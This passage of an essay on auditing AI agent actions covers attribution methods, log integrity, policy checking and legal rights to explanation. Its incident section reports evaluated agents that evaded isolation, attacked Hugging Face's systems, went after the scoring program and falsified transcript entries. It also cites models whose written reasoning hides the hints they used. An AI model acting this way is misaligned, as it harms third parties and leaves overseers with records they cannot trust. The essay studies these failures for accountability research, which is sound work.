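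The arrow from the AI agent to the airline represents delegation, so the airline keeps some responsibility for the outcome. *PROV-DM* uses "responsibility" very broadly, since even a grammar checker can count as an agent in preparing a document. It also lets a graph have its own provenance, which matters if the airline and the customer each produce a different account of the same cancellation.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to AI agents that steer larger workflows, because the existing extensions for software agents predate them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. For example, a false entry in an agent's memory can lead to a cancellation without justifying it. Two different runs can also rest on the same evidence, so a list of the evidence is not enough to reconstruct the steps the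 agent took.

### Why this action, and where this value came from

"Why did you cancel my booking?" and "Where did you get that reservation number?" are about the same action but have different answers. The answer to the first is in the refund policy and the customer's "yes", and the answer to the second is in the customer's original request. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the question part of the task. Given an action, the history before it and a question, a program must find the step where the relevant basis first took effect, called the source, and the later steps that carried that basis to the action.

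The benchmark has 1,396 questions about simulated runs, mostly in customer service. A typical run has 23 steps before the action, and the source of the action is five steps before it. GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers and people checked them. For 17.6% of the answers, at least one of two reviewers flagged that another source was also plausible, so careful readers can disagree about where an action came from.

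Liu and colleagues' method uses three small open models to compare the actual action with an alternative that lacks the feature in question, such as going ahead without committing to that reservation number. For each model, it measures how strongly each part of the history affects the model's preference between the two actions, and gives extra weight to parts that resemble the question. If all three models yield the same source, the program accepts it. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses among their top candidates.

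On 1,041 test questions, the method found the source 64.5% of the time, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tested. The average hides large differences:

| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
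| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Without the flagged questions, the method's overall lead shrinks to 2.5 points, and Sonnet is slightly ahead if the four types count equally. Neither is reliable enough to settle a dispute.

When the method misidentified the source of a value, it usually chose a later mention. In one run, a shop's agent found a customer's new ZIP code in an old order and used it twice. The method traced the second use to the first instead of to the old order, which a simple text search for the code would have found. Searching is harder when an agent calculates or rewords a value, which is a good reason to record derivations during the run instead of inferring them afterwards.

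The three small models never had access to the model that had acted. Some of them found sources better than that model did when Liu and colleagues used it in the same role, although they often chose different actions from it. This suggests that the method measures how well a step fits the question, not what caused the agent to act. Liu and colleagues state that their traces do not establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility to anyone.

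### Checking a policy against a trace

The shop's agent in these runs must list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. For cancellations, we can write this policy as a formula over traces:

for every step i and booking r: if cancel(r) happens at i, then there are steps k < j < i with propose(r) at k and yes(r) at j.

Temporal logic, which has operators for time, shortens this to □(cancel(r) → ◆(yes(r) ∧ ◆propose(r))), where □ means "at every step" and ◆ means "at some earlier step". A program can check the formula in one pass through the log by keeping a list of the bookings proposed and a list of those confirmed. Suppose the customer has two bookings and the agent cancels 59XX6W:

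| Logged before the cancellation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| propose(59XX6W), yes(59XX6W) | complies |
| propose(59XX6W), propose(XEHM4B), yes(XEHM4B) | violates |
| propose(59XX6W), propose(XEHM4B), yes(booking not recorded) | undecidable |

The third verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proves that if a log's format omits a field that a policy needs, no number of logged events will make the policy decidable. So before the airline designs the log, it has to know which policies it will need to check.

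The formula has the usual weaknesses of an encoded rule. Someone has to decide whether "sure, go ahead" counts as yes(59XX6W). The formula also accepts a "yes" that the customer later withdrew, unless its author adds a condition that rules it out.

### What an auditor needs

Nian and colleagues define five dimensions of auditability and argue that a defensible audit needs all of them. Most of the examples in the table are theirs.

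| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but not the query or the data returned. |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email but not that a filter had blocked an earlier version. |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | The log has no field for approvals. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made a call but not the one that delegated the task. |
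| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the record? | Anyone with access to the log can edit it unnoticed. |

Wang and colleagues grade the integrity of logs in four levels. At the lowest level, nothing reveals changes to the log. At the second, the log is append-only, so entries can't be deleted or reordered. At the third, the log is hash-chained, meaning each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. At the highest level, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Few of the 71 works they reviewed report any protection against tampering.

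The evidence that current agents keep inadequate records is indirect. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but the scan didn't examine the records.

There is stronger evidence that better logging is practical. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identify the immediate actor well but do not capture the full chain of delegation.

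Recovering lost records is much harder. One method hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote what. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 22% to 24%.

### Does a trace explain a decision?

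Even a complete, signed trace shows only the order of events and the flow of data. If an AI agent read the refund policy and then cancelled the booking, it might have cancelled even if it had not read the policy. To find out, an investigator would have to remove the policy from the history and run the model again, several times if its output is partly random.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with a version of this test, which removes one step at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. Like the but-for test for actual causes, it can miss a cause when another step would have had the same effect. If the reservation number appears in two messages, for example, removing either one may change nothing. The test also needed about 41 model runs per question, and they ran it on the small stand-in models, so its results do not show what the original model would have done.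 The soid tool answers such questions exactly, but not for programs of this kind.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not fully explain their decisions. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

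The experiment tested models from early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. A plan that takes thousands of steps probably leaves more evidence in the written reasoning. But the experiment shows that an auditor can't conclude that something had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. For example, an agent's reasoning might cite only the refund policy even if an irrelevant remark by the customer changed the decision.

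### Reconstructing an incident from its records

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

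Participation was easier to establish, because investigators could match a message on the board with the action that posted it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The investigators could also trace some delegation. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

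The evidence about motives comes mainly from the written reasoning. METR had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about, or access to, the program that scored their tasks | 97 |
| solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
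| helping other agents | 21 |

According to the labels, the scoring program was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, and many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

The reasoning also revealed a mistaken belief that the actions alone would not have shown. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's setup did not check transcripts, so they could have submitted the answers.

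Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. What the agents wrote is good evidence that they had this information but, for the reasons above, weaker evidence of why they acted as they did.

Because of the same false belief, agents falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command when another had run. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Signing the log would not have solved this by itself, because a signature protects false entries as well as true ones. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which makes that reasoning somewhat more credible, though METR doesn't know why they left it alone.

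The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the two models known to be involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident it would have caught any.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information. However, METR reports that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a separate reconstruction, with key findings validated by outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. METR did not check that report's claims.

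METR also could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not rerun an agent after correcting its false belief about scoring to see whether it would still have joined the attack.

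## From explanation to accountability

METR reconstructed much of what the OpenAI agents did, but it had no power to make anyone answer for it. The case for formal explanations usually assumes that the one helps with the other:

1. To answer for a decision, someone must be able to show what it rested on.
2. A formal account shows what the decision rested on.
3. Formal accounts therefore support accountability.

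The conclusion is modest if "support" means that a formal account supplies something accountability needs, but false if it means that whoever holds the account will answer for the decision. Both premises also need qualifying.

### Answering without an explanation

A company may be liable for harm that nobody can explain. The legal scholar Rüdiger Wilhelmi described how in a 2023 seminar talk, collected in *Accountable Software Systems* by Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues. Under strict liability, an injured person must show the harm, the defendant's involvement in a particular activity such as road traffic, and that this involvement caused the harm, but not that anyone breached a duty. When a product is opaque, product liability law can also oblige the producer to disclose evidence, or shift the burden of proof onto the producer, so that the opacity disadvantages the producer.

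So the owner of a self-driving car may owe compensation even if nobody learns why the car turned. Someone still has to show that the car caused the injury, which is a question about actual causes. And compensation would not answer all of applicant B's questions, such as whether the bank treated him like everybody else.

### Proving the use of a secret rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), show how the bank could prove that without disclosing its rule. They aim at procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule in every case. In the loan example, their approach would work roughly like this:

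1. Before it considers any applications, the bank combines its rule with a long random number, computes a short code from the two, and publishes the code. This is a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can recover the rule from the code, and the bank cannot later find a different rule that fits it.
2. The bank decides B's application and sends him the refusal with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that some rule fits the published code and turns B's data into a refusal, but reveals nothing else about the rule.
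3. B, or anyone he asks, checks the proof with a short program.
4. If a dispute arises, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule and the random number, and can check that they match the code.

The bank now can't make up a stricter rule for B, or change the rule after he complains. But the committed rule could contain a line that refuses B by name, and the proof would still be valid. So someone has to inspect the rule, or the bank has to prove more about it, such as that it takes no names as input. The proof also takes B's data as given, so it would not expose a wrong salary in the bank's files.

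B would know that his refusal followed from the bank's committed rule, but not that citizenship had anything to do with it. The first premise is therefore too strong if it means showing the basis to the person affected, though it is more plausible if it means showing a court or regulator.

The bank could combine the two kinds of account. To prove that B would have got the loan as a citizen, it would only have to run the committed rule on one more instance and prove that the result is a loan. Proving a sufficient reason would be harder, because a sufficient reason covers many instances at once.

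### Can people use a correct explanation?

Even an explanation that shows exactly what a decision rested on may not help the person who receives it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which people misused explanations of AI decisions, even when they had a background in AI. Other studies it cites found that people rely too much on algorithmic recommendations, partly because they trust the accompanying explanations too much. These findings concern explanations in general. A logical guarantee rules out a false explanation, but it could also make people trust a bad decision more.

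Interviews about French housing benefits give more specific evidence. Denis Merigoux, who spoke at the same seminar, works on Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code. French law requires agencies to publish the source code of such systems, a summary of how they work, and a detailed, legible explanation of each decision. The housing benefits code, written in COBOL and dating from 1995, was unreadable. The agency had reduced about 300 pages of rules to a two-page summary, which left out edge cases that together covered the entire population. Merigoux's team checked every government system that should provide individual explanations and found that none did.

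The team then interviewed social workers and agency staff. Junior social workers trusted the algorithm completely. More senior ones understood roughly how it worked but couldn't connect it to the law behind it. Merigoux concluded that to contest a result or find a bug, people need an explanation that links the law, the code and the steps of the calculation. The justifications that logic programs print come close to this if each rule cites its source. A sufficient reason does not, because it lists facts about the claimant but no rules.

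The interviews show what staff lack, but not how well claimants would do with better explanations. A direct test would give people a mix of right and wrong decisions, each with a formal explanation, and count how many of the wrong decisions they contest. Asking whether they found the explanations satisfying would not measure this.

Different recipients also need different explanations. B needs to know what would have got him the loan, whereas a programmer looking for a bug needs the derivation. Lima and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that they lack collateral. The explanation may be correct, but an applicant without assets cannot act on it.

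### Who gets the blame

Lima and colleagues also argue that explanations can weaken accountability by moving blame away from a system's designers. It could move in two directions:

- To the algorithm. People judge blame partly by an agent's reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may look like something that can deserve blame.
- To the person affected. An explanation such as "with a permanent job, you would have got the loan" suggests that the applicant was in control of the outcome.

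Designers choose which explanations people see, so they could encourage either mistake. Lima and colleagues suggest, though only briefly, that the people who operate such systems may also receive blame that belongs to designers.

Lima and colleagues make a conceptual argument and did not test it experimentally. The studies they cite show that people blame AI systems whether or not the systems provide explanations, but not that adding an explanation increases the blame. For example, participants blamed algorithms that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. The worry about applicants still seems reasonable, because a contrastive reason always concerns the applicant's features and never the bank's rule. No contrastive reason can express that B would also have got the loan if the bank had not favoured EU citizens.

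In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) reach a more favourable conclusion about a different recipient, the person who makes the final decision. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last and excludes her. If the ranking depended on her race and gender, and nobody could have foreseen this, perhaps no one deserves the blame. They propose that Herbert, the human resources manager, should often make such decisions himself, with the system only giving recommendations.

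A person in charge is fully responsible for a decision only if they know what they are doing. Herbert therefore needs the reasons for the system's output, above all when he disagrees with it, because he can't otherwise tell whether it reflects something he missed or a bias. Once he knows the reasons, he can reject a bad one, and he deserves blame if he knowingly follows it. Baum and colleagues add that the prospect of blame would give him an incentive to decide carefully.

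The same applies to a loan officer who gets a recommendation to refuse B but has seen the employer's letter confirming that B's job is now permanent. If the system gives "no permanent job" as a reason, the officer can see that it used an outdated fact. The officer could not tell this from an unexplained score.

The two arguments are compatible because Baum and colleagues want a decision-maker to have reasons before deciding, while Lima and colleagues worry mostly about explanations that come afterwards. But the loan officer can fairly be blamed only if the officer has the time and authority to overrule the system. An officer who must clear two hundred files a day lacks that time and would mainly take the blame for the bank.

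### A right to the procedure "actually applied"

European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what that right covers in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet pleaded trade secrecy. It told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her information that suggested her credit was very good.

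An expert appointed by a Vienna court said that CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result.

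A contrastive reason with its witness fits that last suggestion. The bank could tell B that he would have got the loan with a permanent job, or with EU citizenship. If the missing condition were a salary, the word "far" suggests the bank should also give the threshold. But a contrastive reason doesn't show which data the program used. The job-first program read B's salary and the citizenship-first program did not, so the bank should also use the trace to list the data that were read. For any system of realistic size, the full trace by itself would fail the test, as would the full formula, although the bank's one-line rule is hardly complex.

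"Equal weighting" would not meet the test even if it were true. B's job and citizenship each have a corrected Shapley score of 1/2, and either one would have got him the loan. Suppose another bank lends only to citizens with permanent jobs, and refuses someone who has neither. The scores are again 1/2 each, but this applicant would need both, so an applicant cannot learn from the scores whether one change is enough.

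The words "actually applied" also rule out explaining a simplified copy of the system instead of the system itself. This mattered to CK because there were clear signs that the phone company had received a different assessment from the one she was shown. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual result.

Trade secrecy may limit what CK learns, but it does not justify telling her nothing. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Contrastive reasons help here because they reveal little. B's two reasons reveal two rows of the bank's table, though applicants could reconstruct the rest if enough of them compared their letters.

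The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when taking the final step.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of both the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, as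 Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes.

An account of the function a system computes cannot describe the system's role in a decision. B's sufficient reason would be the same whether the program refused him automatically or a loan officer treated its output as one opinion among several. To describe the role, the bank would need a description of its whole procedure and a record of B's case, such as a provenance graph. A sufficient reason seems a natural choice for the "main elements", and B has only one. A has two, and the bank could pick the one that omits citizenship, so for A it would be safer to give the complete reason, which combines both.

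It is doubtful whether B can use this right yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that it kept the Act's general starting date in August 2026 but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

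However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed parts. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before those parts apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the Act doesn't let B rely on Article 86 against a system that his bank is using in December 2026, unless the bank redesigns it after the end of 2027.

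Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a federation of consumer organisations, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC wants official guidelines to require explanations that help people recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. Under such guidelines, B would learn that his citizenship played a part, even if the bank preferred to cite his job. Article 86 does not mention trade secrets, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law.

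### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not enough.

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued Circular 2022-03 on complex algorithms. In the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, lenders that use AI must still disclose the specific principal reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but left the regulation in place. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports a new Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, with much the same message. The magazine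 may have confused the two circulars, because their numbers and subjects are so similar.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the summary of its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, does not mention the notices of reasons.

The regulation's official commentary has long required the stated reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, so a notice's accuracy depends on how the program reached its decision. The job-first program never checked A's citizenship, so "no job and no citizenship" would be a true sufficient reason but an inaccurate notice. For B, both programs checked the job and citizenship, and his only sufficient reason consists of exactly these two. A trace alone would be a poor basis for the notice, since the job-first trace also includes his high salary, which is irrelevant.

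The commentary also lets a lender that uses a scoring system cite the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below the average. Like SHAP, this method compares the applicant with other people, so it need not identify what the decision depended on. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, or what would have changed the result. It can therefore keep its formula and weights secret, but its notice may give B no usable advice.

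The table applies all three duties to B, assuming for the sake of comparison that each covers his bank.

| Duty | Answer that would probably meet it | Answer that would not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | the data used, and the fact that either a permanent job or citizenship would have brought the loan | "we gave your data equal weight" |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the program's part and the staff's part in the refusal, and the two missing conditions | the two missing conditions alone |
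| Regulation B | employment and citizenship as the principal reasons | "you did not meet our internal standards" |

### What institutions have to supply

A formal account can establish that B's lack of both a job and citizenship guaranteed the refusal, that having either one would have changed the decision, and that the bank followed the rule it had committed to. None of these facts makes the refusal lawful or unlawful, or obliges anyone to act on it.

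Computer scientists sometimes define accountability in a way that a formal account does seem to satisfy. At the 2023 seminar, Robert Künnemann presented a tool for verifying security protocols. In his definition, a protocol provides accountability for a property if it can always correctly determine which parties caused a violation of that property. This is useful for finding out who cheated, but if the property is "the bank applies its rule", nobody violated it in B's case, and the definition identifies no one for B to complain about. Under Bovens's definition, the bank would have to justify the rule itself to a forum.

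Someone must first have a duty to explain the decision. CK had no contract with the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, and the phone company that refused her had not calculated the score. The law required Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. Analysis of the scoring formula could not have determined who had that duty.

Accountability also requires a standard for judging the decision, and that standard can change while the facts stay the same. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, so a lending rule could be discriminatory because of its effects on a protected group, even if it never mentioned the group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the amended regulation expressly eliminates this test from 21 July. A solver could prove the same facts about a lender's rule before and after that date, but an applicant could no longer use the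 regulation to challenge the rule's effects.

A forum has to be able to demand the account, check it and act on it. The French agencies had a legal duty to explain individual decisions, but that was not enough to make them do so. In CK's case, the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain itself, and an Austrian court confirmed in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that decision but refused, on the grounds that the company had already told CK enough.

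Finally, accountability requires a remedy. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. These rights could help B if the bank has overlooked his permanent job. If the bank's facts are right and its rule is lawful, he may get a full explanation and still be refused the loan. CK had to wait until February 2025 for the Court of Justice to rule on what explanation Dun & Bradstreet owed her, and the ruling did not cover the phone contract.
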